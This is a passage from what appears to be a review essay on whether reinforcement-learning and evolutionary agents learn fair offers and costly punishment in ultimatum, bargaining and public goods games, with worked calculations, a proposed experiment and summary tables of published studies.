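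In a ten-unit version of the game with nine strategies on each side, proposers learn much faster than responders under this rule. Suppose each player starts with propensities that add up to 10, spread evenly, so that each strategy has a probability of 11 per cent. If a proposer asks for 5 and gets it, the probability of repeating that demand rises to 41 per cent. If a responder accepts an offer of 1, only 1 is added to her propensity, and the probability of using the same plan again rises to 19 per cent. Proposers can therefore give up on extreme demands before responders have learned to accept them.

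The human data came from Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, where subjects played ten rounds against different opponents. In the first round, the most common demand in every country was half the sum. By the tenth, it was still half in Slovenia and the United States but had risen to 60 per cent in Israel. Japan had peaks at 55 and 60 per cent. Roth and Erev based their simulated players' starting behaviour on the choices people made in the first two rounds. In the Israeli simulations, the most common demand typically moved from 5 to 6 by about the fourth round. In the Slovenian ones, it was typically still 5 after 1,000 rounds.

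The same rule also quickly reached the subgame perfect outcome in a market where buyers competed for one object, and largely reached it in a small public goods game, as people did. This is good evidence that slow learning can preserve refusals in one game but not in another. But it doesn't rule out a taste for fairness, since Fehr and Schmidt's model also predicts that competition will drive up bids in a market. Because the simulated players took their starting point from people, the results explain why refusals last but not why people refuse in the first place.

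Roth and Erev also ran simulations of 100,000 rounds from random starting points. In one version, players dropped strategies they almost never used, and the most common demand at the end was 9 out of 10 units in only 5 of 100 runs. In another, players kept experimenting and gradually forgot old payoffs, and the most common demand was 8 in 80 runs and 9 in another 12. When they extended five runs of that second version to a million rounds, all five ended with demands of 9. Software agents can easily play a million rounds, which no human subject will ever do, so they could still lose a habit that looks permanent in people.

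### Generous offers without much willingness to refuse

Other evolutionary models produce generous proposers more easily than responders who reject low offers. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014), 1,000 simulated players passed on their strategies in proportion to their earnings over 10,000 generations. Each player's offer and minimum acceptable share varied randomly around its inherited values. More randomness raised offers, because proposers left a margin of safety, but the average inherited minimum did not rise.

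As Ichinose and Sayama describe it, the approach of Rand and colleagues (2013) instead adds noise to selection, so responders who do badly by refusing offers sometimes survive and proposers have to allow for them.

*Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness* (Chen, Belmonte and Griffin, 2020) also reports a gap between offers and the minimums responders will accept, in a model where players copy those richer than themselves. When living costs were low, offers mostly settled between 42 and 54 per cent of the sum, and minimums between 15 and 31 per cent. In a population with random minimums, a proposer who offers a share *s* has a chance *s* of being accepted and then keeps 1 − *s*, so the best offer is one half. Responders do best by accepting any offer, but players only move towards values that others already hold, so the minimum stops falling once everyone holds the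 same values.

These results are another reason to be careful about inferring fairness from offers. A group of reward-seeking agents could offer nearly half to everyone and still accept most of the lower offers made by an agent from outside the group.

### When refusing pays later

If the same players meet again, refusing a low offer can be strategic punishment. Under the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if players are patient enough and each gets more on average than the others could hold them down to. In the four-unit game, the proposer can always secure 2 by offering 2, and the responder can always secure 1 by accepting every offer. Any average between an even split and a 3–1 split is therefore possible in equilibrium.

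Suppose the proposer offers 2 until the responder accepts an offer of 1, and then offers 1 forever. If she refuses an offer of 1, she gets nothing now and 2 in each later round, which is worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is again the chance of another round. If she accepts, she gets 1 now and in each later round, which is worth 1/(1 − *δ*). Refusing is at least as good when 2*δ* ≥ 1, so her threat to refuse, which is not credible in a single game, becomes credible when *δ* is at least one half.

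More patience makes longer resistance worthwhile. If the proposer gives in after *n* refusals, a responder does at least as well by holding out as by accepting low offers from the start, provided *δ*ⁿ is at least one half. That allows up to six refusals at *δ* = 0.9 and up to 68 at *δ* = 0.99.

The folk theorem shows that refusing a low offer can increase an agent's long-run reward, but it doesn't predict that agents will learn to refuse, because accepting 1 forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The agents also need a way to connect a refusal with the better offers that follow. If the designers count each game's reward separately and give later games no weight, the agent behaves as if *δ* were 0. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* uses the prospect of better future offers to explain fair splits among Q-learners,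 which estimate the long-run value of each action.

Reputation can make it worthwhile to refuse low offers even among strangers, without repeated play with one partner. Ichinose and Sayama credit Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) with showing that fairness can evolve when proposers know what responders have accepted before. In the four-unit game, suppose a proposer learns the responder's record with probability *w*, offers 2 to anyone known to refuse 1, and offers 1 to everyone else. A responder who refuses low offers earns 2*w* on average, and one who accepts them earns 1, so refusing earns more once *w* is above one half. If proposers instead offered 2 to responders with no known record, refusing would earn more whenever there was any chance of the record being known.

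Ichinose and Sayama raise the objection that proposers might avoid responders known for holding out. A tough responder would then get better offers but fewer of them.

Even a chance of another offer can make refusal worthwhile. Ichinose and Sayama added a version in which the same pair may play again after a rejection, with no memory of earlier offers. Responders' minimums rose in this version too, but only when the chance of another attempt was about 80 per cent or more. In the four-unit game, for example, if a refusal leads to another offer 80 per cent of the time, holding out for 2 is worthwhile as long as at least a quarter of offers are 2. If the chance is only 50 per cent, holding out just breaks even, even when every new offer is 2.

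### Refusing with nothing to gain

Refusing a low offer in a single anonymous game brings none of these later benefits. An agent may still refuse because its designers included fairness in its reward, as some have done by adding inequity aversion, or because it learned from human data. It may also have learned to refuse in repeated games and kept doing so in single ones.

Such a failure can raise the agent's average reward. Suppose an agent can't tell single games from repeated ones, and that one refusal in a repeated game secures offers of 2 from then on. With *δ* at 0.9, a repeated game lasts ten rounds on average. Over ten rounds, an agent that refuses once and then receives 2 in each of the other nine earns 18, while one that accepts 1 every time earns 10. In a single game, the agent loses 1 by refusing. Always refusing the first low offer therefore earns more on average if more than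 one game in nine is repeated.

Researchers disagree about whether something similar explains human punishment. Hagen and Hammerstein (2006) argued that people in the laboratory follow habits suited to a life in which they usually met others again and seldom acted anonymously. Delton and colleagues (2011) supported this view with simulations in which agents had only uncertain clues about whether they would meet again. The agents evolved to be generous even to partners they would probably never meet again, because losing a long relationship did more harm than wasting one favour. Their model dealt with cooperation, not punishment, but the calculation above has the same form.

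Fehr, Gintis and colleagues disagree. They hold that many people have a real preference for rewarding cooperation and punishing unfairness, which they call strong reciprocity, and that people act on it knowing they will gain nothing. Their case rests partly on the finding that people refuse low offers more often when others will hear about it. People who respond to an audience can presumably tell when they don't have one, and some still refuse then.

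Gale and colleagues strongly favour habit as the explanation. They compare refusing a low offer to tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again, which most people do because not tipping would feel uncomfortable. On their account, anger at a low offer is the feeling of following a learned reflex, and people talk about fairness only afterwards. They cite an experiment on a different bargaining game, in which Binmore and colleagues steered groups of subjects towards different outcomes. Each group later described as fair something close to what it had ended up doing. Gale and colleagues also complain that one can fit almost any result by choosing a suitable notion of fairness.

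Ordinary laboratory data can't easily settle this dispute. The habit view seems to predict that refusals will fade as people get used to single games, but Cooper and Dutcher found that responders refused very low offers more often with experience. This is evidence against the idea that refusals are a simple mistake. Still, a few dozen rounds may be too few to undo a lifetime's habit, especially if people rarely see low offers.

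The two views could also both be partly right. Repeated dealings could have given people a preference that they now hold for its own sake, in which case one view would explain where the preference came from and the other would describe what people want today. For an artificial agent, the practical question is whether it keeps refusing low offers once it has plenty of evidence that refusing doesn't increase its reward.

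### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A researcher can answer that question more directly with software agents than with people, because she controls their whole history. She would train one group in repeated games with *δ* well above one half, and a second group only in single games with changing, anonymous partners. Both groups would start without human data, and their only reward would be units. She would then give both groups the test described earlier, in which learning is stopped and a stranger offers 1 unit.

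Next, she would turn learning back on and have the agents play many more single games against scripted proposers that always offer 1, so refusals can't improve later offers.

| Why the agent refuses | One game, learning off | Many single games, learning on | Does it also happen without repeated training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offers were too rare to teach it to accept | refuses | refusals fade | yes |
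| Refusing brings better offers later, and the agent can recognise a single game | accepts | accepts | no |
| It carries over a habit from repeated games | refuses | refusals fade | no |
| Fairness is part of its reward | refuses | still refuses | yes |
| It copied the habit from human data | refuses | refusals fade if units are the only reward | yes |

The last two rows need extra groups of agents, one with a fairness term in its reward and one trained on human data. The researcher should test the second group both before and after it trains with other agents.

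The equations for the four-unit game suggest how long an agent takes to learn to accept low offers. Moving from 50 to 95 per cent acceptance takes about 3 units of time if every offer is 1, but about 300 if only one offer in a hundred is. An agent that starts out accepting just 1 per cent of low offers needs about 7.5 units to reach 95 per cent, even when every offer is low, because it rarely accepts and so has little chance to learn that accepting earns more reward than rejecting. A researcher running a short test could easily mistake such an agent for one with a lasting preference for rejecting low offers.

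Repeating the training at several values of *δ* would also help. In the four-unit game, strategic refusals should not arise when *δ* is below one half, but an agent whose reward includes fairness should refuse low offers at any value of *δ*.

None of the modelling studies discussed above ran this experiment, though others may have. Roth and Erev kept their simulated players in the game they were learning, and the fairness work described in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* doesn't move agents from repeated to single games. When agents in such studies refuse low offers, the refusals could still be strategic, or they could persist because low offers became rare.

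## Do reinforcement learners settle on fair splits when they bargain with each other?

Reinforcement learners often settle on fair splits, but mainly when the same partners meet many times, remember the previous round and give future rewards a lot of weight. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will bring and updates it as it plays.

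Each entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate in its current situation and now and then takes a random one. It then receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s′*, and updates the entry it has just used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)].

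The square bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. The learning rate *α* sets how far the old estimate moves towards that figure, so when *α* is high, earlier experience soon has little effect on the estimate. The discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count, much as *δ* did in the repeated games above.

### Two agents and three offers

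*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two agents that repeatedly divide a sum of 1, taking turns as proposer. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The responder picks one of the same three numbers as the least it will accept, without seeing the offer, as people do under the strategy method. Each agent has one table for proposing and another for responding. It observes the offer and threshold from the previous round, which gives nine possible situations. Its only reward is the share it receives.

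With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, about 85 per cent of offers and thresholds ended up at 0.5, and nearly all the rest at 0.3. Agents with the same learning rate but a discount factor of 0.1 settled on 0.3. Play was less orderly when the learning rate was 0.9. Some proposers kept offering 0.5 to responders who would have taken 0.3, and proposers that also had a low discount factor made almost random offers while their responders accepted anything.

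A small calculation shows why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose the roles are fixed, a variant in which Zheng and colleagues found much the same results. With *γ* at 0.9, receiving 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 to the responder, and receiving 0.5 in every round is worth 5. Now suppose the responder's estimate for demanding 0.5 is only 2. It tries this demand anyway, the proposer offers 0.3, and both get nothing. If the responder has learned that an even split tends to follow, so that the new situation is worth 5, its estimate becomes

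0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25.

The refusal earns nothing, but its estimated value rises. After five such refusals the estimate passes 3, and the agent starts to refuse low offers routinely. With *γ* at 0.1, accepting 0.3 forever is worth 0.33 and a refusal followed by even splits is worth only 0.06, so refusing never becomes the better choice.

The size of the low offer matters for the same reason. A responder gains by refusing *n* times before getting even splits if *γ*ⁿ × 0.5 is greater than the low offer. Zheng and colleagues varied the low offer, and fair play became less common as it rose and left less to gain from refusing.

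| Low offer | Refusals the responder can afford at *γ* = 0.9 | How much play ended fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 | nearly all |
| 0.25 | 6 | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 1, which only breaks even | about half |

Zheng and colleagues point out that people, like the agents, refuse less often as offers approach half. The resemblance is looser than it looks, because the same responders answered a range of offers in the human experiments, while each point on the agents' curve comes from different agents trained with a different menu.

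### Why some pairs end fair and others unequal

Learning went through two phases. In the first, which lasted about 60,000 rounds, the agents dropped choices that led to failed deals or low payoffs. Responders stopped demanding 0.8 because they rarely got it, and proposers then stopped offering 0.8 because they no longer needed to. Offers of 0.3 to responders that demanded 0.5 also disappeared, because they earned both agents nothing.

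In one of the three remaining combinations, the proposer offers 0.5 to a responder that would accept 0.3. This doesn't last, because the responder gets 0.5 whether it demands 0.5 or 0.3, so its immediate reward gives it no reason to demand more. Eventually the proposer tries offering 0.3, the responder accepts, and the proposer learns to keep the extra 0.2.

Which split the agents settle on then depends on luck and timing. A responder that is getting 0.3 sometimes tries demanding 0.5. If the proposer reacts by raising its offer, both agents earn a steady 0.5, which reinforces their estimates for the even split. If the proposer doesn't react, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3, which reinforces the low split instead. Some pairs also slip early on from an even split to a low one, when the responder randomly lowers its demand and the proposer takes advantage.

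Once the estimates have settled, a pair seldom changes how it splits the money. An extension of Zheng and colleagues' calculation illustrates why an unequal split persists. With *α* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.9, a proposer used to keeping 0.7 values its low offer at 7 and a fair one at 5. The proposer would come to prefer the fair offer only after 16 refusals, with no acceptances in between to restore the estimate. A settled responder tries demanding 0.5 only about once in 300 rounds. The figure of 85 per cent therefore mostly describes how many pairs ended up fair, not how often a typical pair split the money evenly.

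### Is repetition an outside factor?

In earlier models, fairness arose from reputation, spite, empathy or the structure of a population. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no such outside factor is necessary, because agents that maximise only their accumulated reward learn to be fair.

Zheng and colleagues are right that the agents need no taste for fairness. But in the experiment each agent meets the same partner repeatedly and remembers what that partner last did, and classical theory already allows an even split as one of many equilibria under those conditions. The refusals also look strategic. In one set of runs with a low learning rate and a high discount factor, a failed offer of 0.3 led straight to an even split more than 70 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues say short-sighted agents fail because responders have no incentive to hold out unless future rewards guide them.

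The weak pressure on responders to learn to accept low offers probably helps too. In a fair pair, random experimentation produces an offer of 0.3 about once in 300 rounds, so a responder that refuses every such offer loses roughly 0.001 per round out of an income of 0.5.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that this weak pressure isn't enough by itself. In the last part of *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, the proposer remembers only its own previous offer and no longer observes the responder's threshold, while the learning rate and discount factor are still 0.1 and 0.9. When neither agent had any fairness reward, fair play vanished completely and both settled on 0.3. The proposer still earns nothing when the responder refuses, so it does lower its estimate of what that offer is worth. But it can't make one offer after a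 refusal and a different one after an acceptance, so refusing influences it much less.

Neither study removed the other support for fair play, repeated bargaining with the same partner. Zheng and colleagues extended their model to 50 agents arranged in a line, and more than 80 per cent of play was fair there too. But each agent kept separate tables for each of its two neighbours, so the line was still a chain of repeated two-player games.

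The one-shot test would be easy to run on these agents, but the result might mislead. Nothing in the nine situations indicates that a game is the last one. After an even split, a responder offered 0.3 by a stranger would look up its table and probably refuse, as it learned to do in repeated play.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, from the same research group, acknowledges that other models of adaptive learning may reproduce human patterns equally well and that direct tests of reinforcement learning with human subjects are still lacking.

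### An older experiment with and without memory

Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, had two simple learners divide 63 units. The agents had no memory of the previous game and valued each action by its average reward so far, without considering future rewards. Offers settled at a different number below 10 in each run, and the responder learned to accept them. Larger sums gave similar results. This is close to the classical prediction, although the agents had no concept of an equilibrium.

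The researchers then gave both agents a memory of the previous round, and within 2,000 games the offers settled at 55 or 56, apparently out of 100. This doesn't cleanly show that memory produces fairness, because the researchers had also programmed the responder to follow each offer it accepted by demanding at least as much the next time. It therefore refused whenever the proposer tried to offer less. The responder learned what to demand only after a refusal.

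Zhong and colleagues wondered whether the random starting choices explained why play settled at 55 or 56 rather than 50. They could, because the rule would protect almost any offer that the responder had once accepted. The experiment shows that a proposer can learn to satisfy a responder that punishes every cut, but it provides much less evidence about whether a responder would learn by itself to punish cuts.

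### Offers to a group

A single responder who refuses loses the whole offer, but in a group the loss is smaller and less certain. *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) studied a game in which one proposer makes an offer to several responders, who share it equally if enough of them accept. The agents used the Roth–Erev rule described earlier and met in groups drawn at random from a population of 50, so they had no lasting partners whose behaviour they could shape.

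As groups grew, the average threshold rose towards one half. Santos and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sums at stake. A single responder who is offered 0.4 loses 0.4 by refusing. If nine responders share the same offer, each stands to lose only about 0.04, or nothing if the others' responses already decide the outcome, so agents have little reason to learn a low threshold.

An average threshold of one half could come from agents that learned a fairness norm or from agents that picked thresholds at random between 0 and 1. Random choice seems at least as likely, because Santos and colleagues explain the result in terms of agents failing to learn.

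What proposers learned depended on the voting rule. When one acceptance was enough, they offered less to bigger groups, because someone was more likely to accept. When everyone had to accept, they offered more, because they had to satisfy the most demanding responder. People react similarly. In an online experiment reported in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019), participants offered more when more group members had to accept, as selfish proposers also would.

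### Building fairness in

Some researchers try to make agents fair instead of waiting to see whether fairness emerges. They can reward fairness or add partners who already behave fairly.

In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) studied agents that could offer any amount from 0 to 10. Each agent used a single number as both its offer and the least it would accept. It repeatedly compared that number with a nearby one and moved towards whichever earned more. Populations of only learners ended up at about 0.01, even though half of the agents had started near 4.5.

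The learning rule was partly responsible for this result, so it supports the classical prediction less strongly than it appears to. To stop agents getting stuck after failed deals, the researchers had proposers raise their offers and responders lower their demands when both numbers failed. They also report that agents moved down more readily than up, and describe the slide towards zero as an artefact of the learning process. A learner with different adjustments might have stopped at a different point.

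When a third of the population consisted of fixed agents that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less, the learners moved up only to about 2 on average. They reached 4.5 once agents could also drop a partner whose offers fell short of their own demands and link to one of that partner's neighbours. Leaving a partner did more for fairness here than refusal alone, although it isn't a form of costly punishment.

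The tests after training also show that a raw refusal rate can be misleading. In the populations that had settled at 0.01, more than a third of offers still failed. These agents would accept offers close to zero, so they were hardly objecting to unfairness. Presumably their tiny offers sometimes fell slightly short of their tiny demands.

De Jong and colleagues also describe earlier work in which they added inequity aversion to the agents' utility. Up to 100 agents then reached and kept agreements similar to those people make. This is a useful way to design agents, but the agents had the human-like preference from the start.

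*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* reports a more surprising result from its main experiment, in which each agent keeps one table for its own payoff and another for fairness, and chooses by a weighted average of the two. Agents receive a bonus in the fairness table whenever both end the round with the same amount. As the weight on fairness increased from zero, proposers went from offering half about 85 per cent of the time to almost always offering it. Responders first demanded half more often, then switched to accepting 0.3, and demanded half again only when the weight was high.

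The proposers' preference for fairness explains the dip. They keep offering half even to a responder who would take less, so the responder no longer needs to refuse low offers to get half. Many of these responders would accept 0.3 from an outside proposer, although the agents never split the money unevenly among themselves. When only fairness counted, many responders demanded 0.8 from proposers who always offered 0.5. Both then got nothing, but they still earned the bonus because their payoffs were equal.

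### Learning what a simulated person will accept

A proposer can also learn to make fair offers because its responder rejects unfair ones. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) trained proposers against a computer model of a human responder. The model compares each offer with what the responder expected and gives losses extra weight. The proposer chooses from eleven offers, ranging from nothing to the whole sum. It counts how often each offer has been accepted and refused, draws a plausible acceptance rate from those counts, and multiplies that rate by the value of what it would keep. It then makes the offer with the highest result.

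After 10,000 games against a responder in a neutral mood, the proposers had settled on offering half. In longer runs, they learned to offer 60 per cent to a responder in a negative emotional state and 40 per cent to one in a positive state. The researchers modelled the negative state as more sensitivity to losses and the positive state as less.

None of these proposers valued fairness. If a proposer values money in proportion to its amount, offering 60 per cent beats offering half only when the responder accepts an even split less than 80 per cent as often. People almost always accept even splits in ordinary experiments, so the responder in a negative state is tougher than most real ones. The responder model does not learn, so the experiment can't show whether responders trained by reward would learn to refuse offers. It does show how quickly a reward-seeking proposer can learn to make human-looking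 offers to a partner with human-looking demands. Zhong and colleagues had found the same on a smaller scale. When they fixed the responder's minimum at 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40.

### Longer bargaining

In most real negotiations the other side can make a counter-offer, and the classical prediction then depends on the number of rounds. Suppose the sum is worth 1 now and shrinks by 10 per cent each time someone turns down an offer. If there are only two rounds, the second proposer can take almost all of the remaining 0.9, so the first proposer has to offer about 0.9. If there is no deadline, the first proposer's predicted share is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent.

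In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks to make and answer alternating offers. The networks learned to exploit opponents that conceded on a fixed timetable. They learned to cooperate with opponents that answered concessions with concessions, and in some cases they used non-credible threats to force a fairer result. Chang regards this as a departure from classical equilibrium and compares it to models in which bargainers benefit from a reputation for toughness.

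The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for human-like punishment. Holding out can be profitable against an opponent that responds to what its partner does, and a learner that faces such an opponent in many training games can discover this. Walking away at the end of a negotiation would be stronger evidence of such punishment, because no better offer could follow. Chang also reports that the networks cooperated when they played against themselves in a game that let them earn interest, which again gave them something to gain later.

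Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, had trained agents negotiate with people. In their game, "Deal or No Deal", two players divide a pile of five to seven items (books, hats and basketballs). Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each. They alternate offers for up to ten turns, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

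The researchers used no human data in training. They built a population of negotiators by repeatedly adding a new one that did well against a mixture of the earlier ones. They weighted the earlier opponents in that mixture using a solution concept, which is a rule from game theory for selecting an outcome. Most of the agents also searched ahead before each move by simulating how the negotiation might continue, and the researchers chose the quantity for the search to maximize. From more than 100 agents, they picked four with different styles and added one independent learner that had trained by self-play without search.

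In all, 129 people played 547 games against these five agents for real money.

| Agent | What its search tried to increase | Average points for the person | Average points for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | no search | 5.86 | 6.50 |
| Competitive 1 | own points, adjusted for inequity aversion | 5.14 | 5.49 |
| Competitive 2 | own points | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| Cooperative | product of both sides' points | 6.71 | 6.17 |
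| Fair | product of both sides' points | 7.39 | 5.98 |

Pairs of people earned 6.93 points each on average. Only the "fair" agent came close to that, with a combined average of 6.69, and it did so by leaving the human player well ahead. The independent learner got the most for itself, but self-play had not taught it to reach good or fair deals. When it met a copy of itself, the product of the two sides' points was 23.5, or about 4.8 points each, compared with 38.1 when it met people.

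The fair agent and both competitive agents trained with the same solution concept, a form of correlated equilibrium, so it can't explain the differences between them. They differed in the quantity their search was set to increase. The fair agent's search was designed to find the largest product of gains, which defines the Nash bargaining solution, so its designers had built in a standard of fairness. The agent with inequity aversion in its search left people with the fewest points, which shows that borrowing a term from a model of human behaviour doesn't guarantee human-like results. The comparison was also not controlled, because Li and colleagues chose the agents for their contrasting styles.

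People reached a deal in 99.8 per cent of games with each other and 96.2 per cent of games with agents. The extra failures were not necessarily punishment, since a game also ended without a deal when two minutes ran out. The last offer, on the tenth turn, would be a better test of punishment, because whoever receives it is playing an ultimatum game. An experimenter could script that offer and see which agents reject it.

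In the table, "thresholds" means the researchers recorded the lowest offer an agent would accept. This covers only the first of the four tests, whether agents refuse low offers.

| Study | Repetition | Memory | Fairness built in | Outcome | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | same partner | last offer and threshold | none | mostly even, otherwise 0.3 | thresholds |
| *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, main experiment | same partner | last offer and threshold | bonus for equal payoffs | offers of half; many responders would take 0.3 | thresholds |
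| The same study, limited memory and no bonus | same partner | proposer recalls only its own last offer | none | 0.3 | thresholds |
| Zhong and colleagues, no memory | same partner | none | none | below 10 of 63 | acceptance of low offers |
| Zhong and colleagues, with memory | same partner | last round | responder must refuse any cut | 55 or 56 | none; refusals followed a rule |
| Santos and colleagues | random groups | none of particular partners | none | higher offers under stricter voting rules | thresholds |
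| De Jong and colleagues, learners only | network neighbours | none of particular partners | none | about 0.01 of 10 | thresholds |
| De Jong and colleagues, with fixed agents and a choice of partners | changing neighbours | none of particular partners | fair examples | about 4.5 of 10 | thresholds |
| Nobandegani and colleagues | same simulated responder | counts of acceptances | in the responder model | offers of 40, 50 or 60% | none; responder did not learn |
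| Chang | several rounds per negotiation | some opponents react to earlier offers | some opponents reciprocate | fairer results against those opponents | none separate from later offers |
| Li and colleagues | up to ten turns per game | offers in the current game | in the search of three agents | varied with the agent | none separate from later offers |

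## Do agents trained together in group dilemmas learn to punish at a cost?

Agents trained together in group dilemmas learn to punish, but usually because their designers gave them a reason to, such as envy, a bounty or a bonus for siding with the majority. The best-known exception is a pair of price-setting algorithms, and economists disagree about what the algorithms learned.

### Why punishment is hard to learn

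In the public goods game described earlier, a free-rider ends a round with 44 tokens while three contributors have 24 each. Suppose one contributor spends 4 tokens a round on punishment, which cancels the gain from free-riding, and the free-rider starts contributing after five rounds. The punisher has spent 20 tokens by then, but she now gets 32 a round instead of 24, so she recovers her costs within three rounds.

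The other two contributors also get 8 extra tokens a round, without paying for the punishment. Each contributor would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, and if they all do, nobody punishes. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It doesn't arise in the ultimatum game, where a responder who wins better offers by refusing keeps the whole benefit.

Someone who understands the game could still work out that punishing is worthwhile if the group stays together, but a learner has to find this out by trying it, and for five rounds punishing only lowers its reward. Punishing occasionally doesn't help much, because if contributors cancel the free-rider's 12-token gain in only one round out of ten, the free-rider still gains almost 11 tokens a round on average. Contributors therefore have to punish regularly before the free-rider can learn to contribute, but they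 get no reward for punishing until it does.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reviews several ways around the problem. A group can punish members who fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on. Members can pay in advance into a central fund that pays for punishment. A society can let punishers take the offender's property. Punishers can also earn a good reputation that brings them better partners. Researchers have tried versions of the last two with learning agents.

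### Envy and guilt in two apple games

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues put groups of five agents into two video games in which each apple is worth 1 point. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, and the agents who stay can eat the apples.

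In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to fire a beam that fined another agent 50. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with people, giving up 1 token removed only 3 from the target. Even with this option, ordinary reward learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

Hughes and colleagues then added inequity aversion to the agents' reward, using Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They tested the formula's two parts separately, likening one to envy, a dislike of being behind, and the other to guilt, a dislike of being ahead. Because agents pick apples at different moments, they had agents compare running totals in which rewards counted for less over time, and let every agent see everyone's total.

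A single envious agent among the five was enough to protect the apples in Harvest. The formula shows why it was willing to give up points to fine others. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 5 on being behind, so in a group of five, each point an agent is behind another lowers its reward by 1.25. Suppose one agent is 10 points ahead and the rest are level with the envious agent. Envy then lowers the envious agent's reward by 12.5. If it fines the leader, it gives up 1 point and falls 1 point behind the other three, which lowers its reward by another 3.75. But it is no longer behind the leader, so it ends up 7.75 better off.

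The agent loses apples when it fines another, but the fine immediately increases the quantity the agent is trained to maximise, and no other agent shares that increase. Envy therefore solves both the problem of delay and the temptation to leave punishing to others. When Hughes and colleagues delivered the envy signal late, the policing stopped working. The envy weight of 5 is higher than the 4 that Fehr and Schmidt assigned to their most envious tenth of people.

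With this policing, the agents ate many more apples than before, but fines wiped out a large part of the gain. In Cleanup, envy didn't help at all. Hughes and colleagues suggest that punishing an agent for eating apples may push it to try something else but doesn't make cleaning the river more attractive. Guilt worked there without punishment, and in groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river. But most of the group had to be guilty, because selfish agents could easily exploit the others.

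In another of their games, this kind of envy led agents to harm another agent that had done nothing except start with more. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent can press a button that removes whatever apples the richer one has left. Envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples by doing so, and ordinary reward learners did not. People refuse unequal splits less often when the proposer isn't to blame, but the formula doesn't account for blame.

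Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could emerge by itself if agents' motives evolved. Clifton's question depends on that possibility.

### A bounty on rule-breakers

Another approach is to reward agents for punishing. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained groups of agents to gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry. Agents rarely connected the loss to the poisonous berry, because they had eaten many others in the meantime.

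The researchers supplied a rule against eating the poisonous berry. An agent that broke it appeared in a different colour to the other agents, but not to itself. Normally, an agent that used the punishing beam lost 20 points and its target lost 35. If the target was marked as an offender, the punisher instead gained a net 15 points, about the value of four berries.

Without a rule against eating the poisonous berry, agents never learned to avoid it. With the rule they did, and the group's total reward was higher even after subtracting what was lost to punishment. In a third version, the researchers also banned a harmless berry, and for a while in the middle of training these groups earned the highest reward of the three. The extra ban created more offenders, so agents got more practice at chasing and hitting them. Punishment became quick and reliable, which taught agents which berries to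 leave alone.

The agents first learned to stop shooting at unmarked agents, then to hit marked ones more often, and only then to eat fewer forbidden berries. Among the 15 groups trained with just the useful rule, those that did more punishing early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker in groups with both rules (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

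Köster and colleagues also tested trained agents with learning switched off, placing each one in an otherwise empty room with a marked player. Agents trained with the extra rule fired sooner. The test resembles the one proposed earlier for refusals, but it can't show whether agents would punish at a loss, because hitting a marked player had always earned them 15 points. To find out whether agents would keep punishing without that reward, the researchers would have to remove it and let the agents keep learning.

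In the groups without rules, punishing never earned agents a reward, and they gave it up fastest. Those agents also had nothing to gain by deterring anyone, because a poisoned agent harmed only itself and berries were plentiful, so the result is weak evidence against costly punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi make a related criticism, that the game contains no conflict between individual and group interests.

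### Learning what the group punishes

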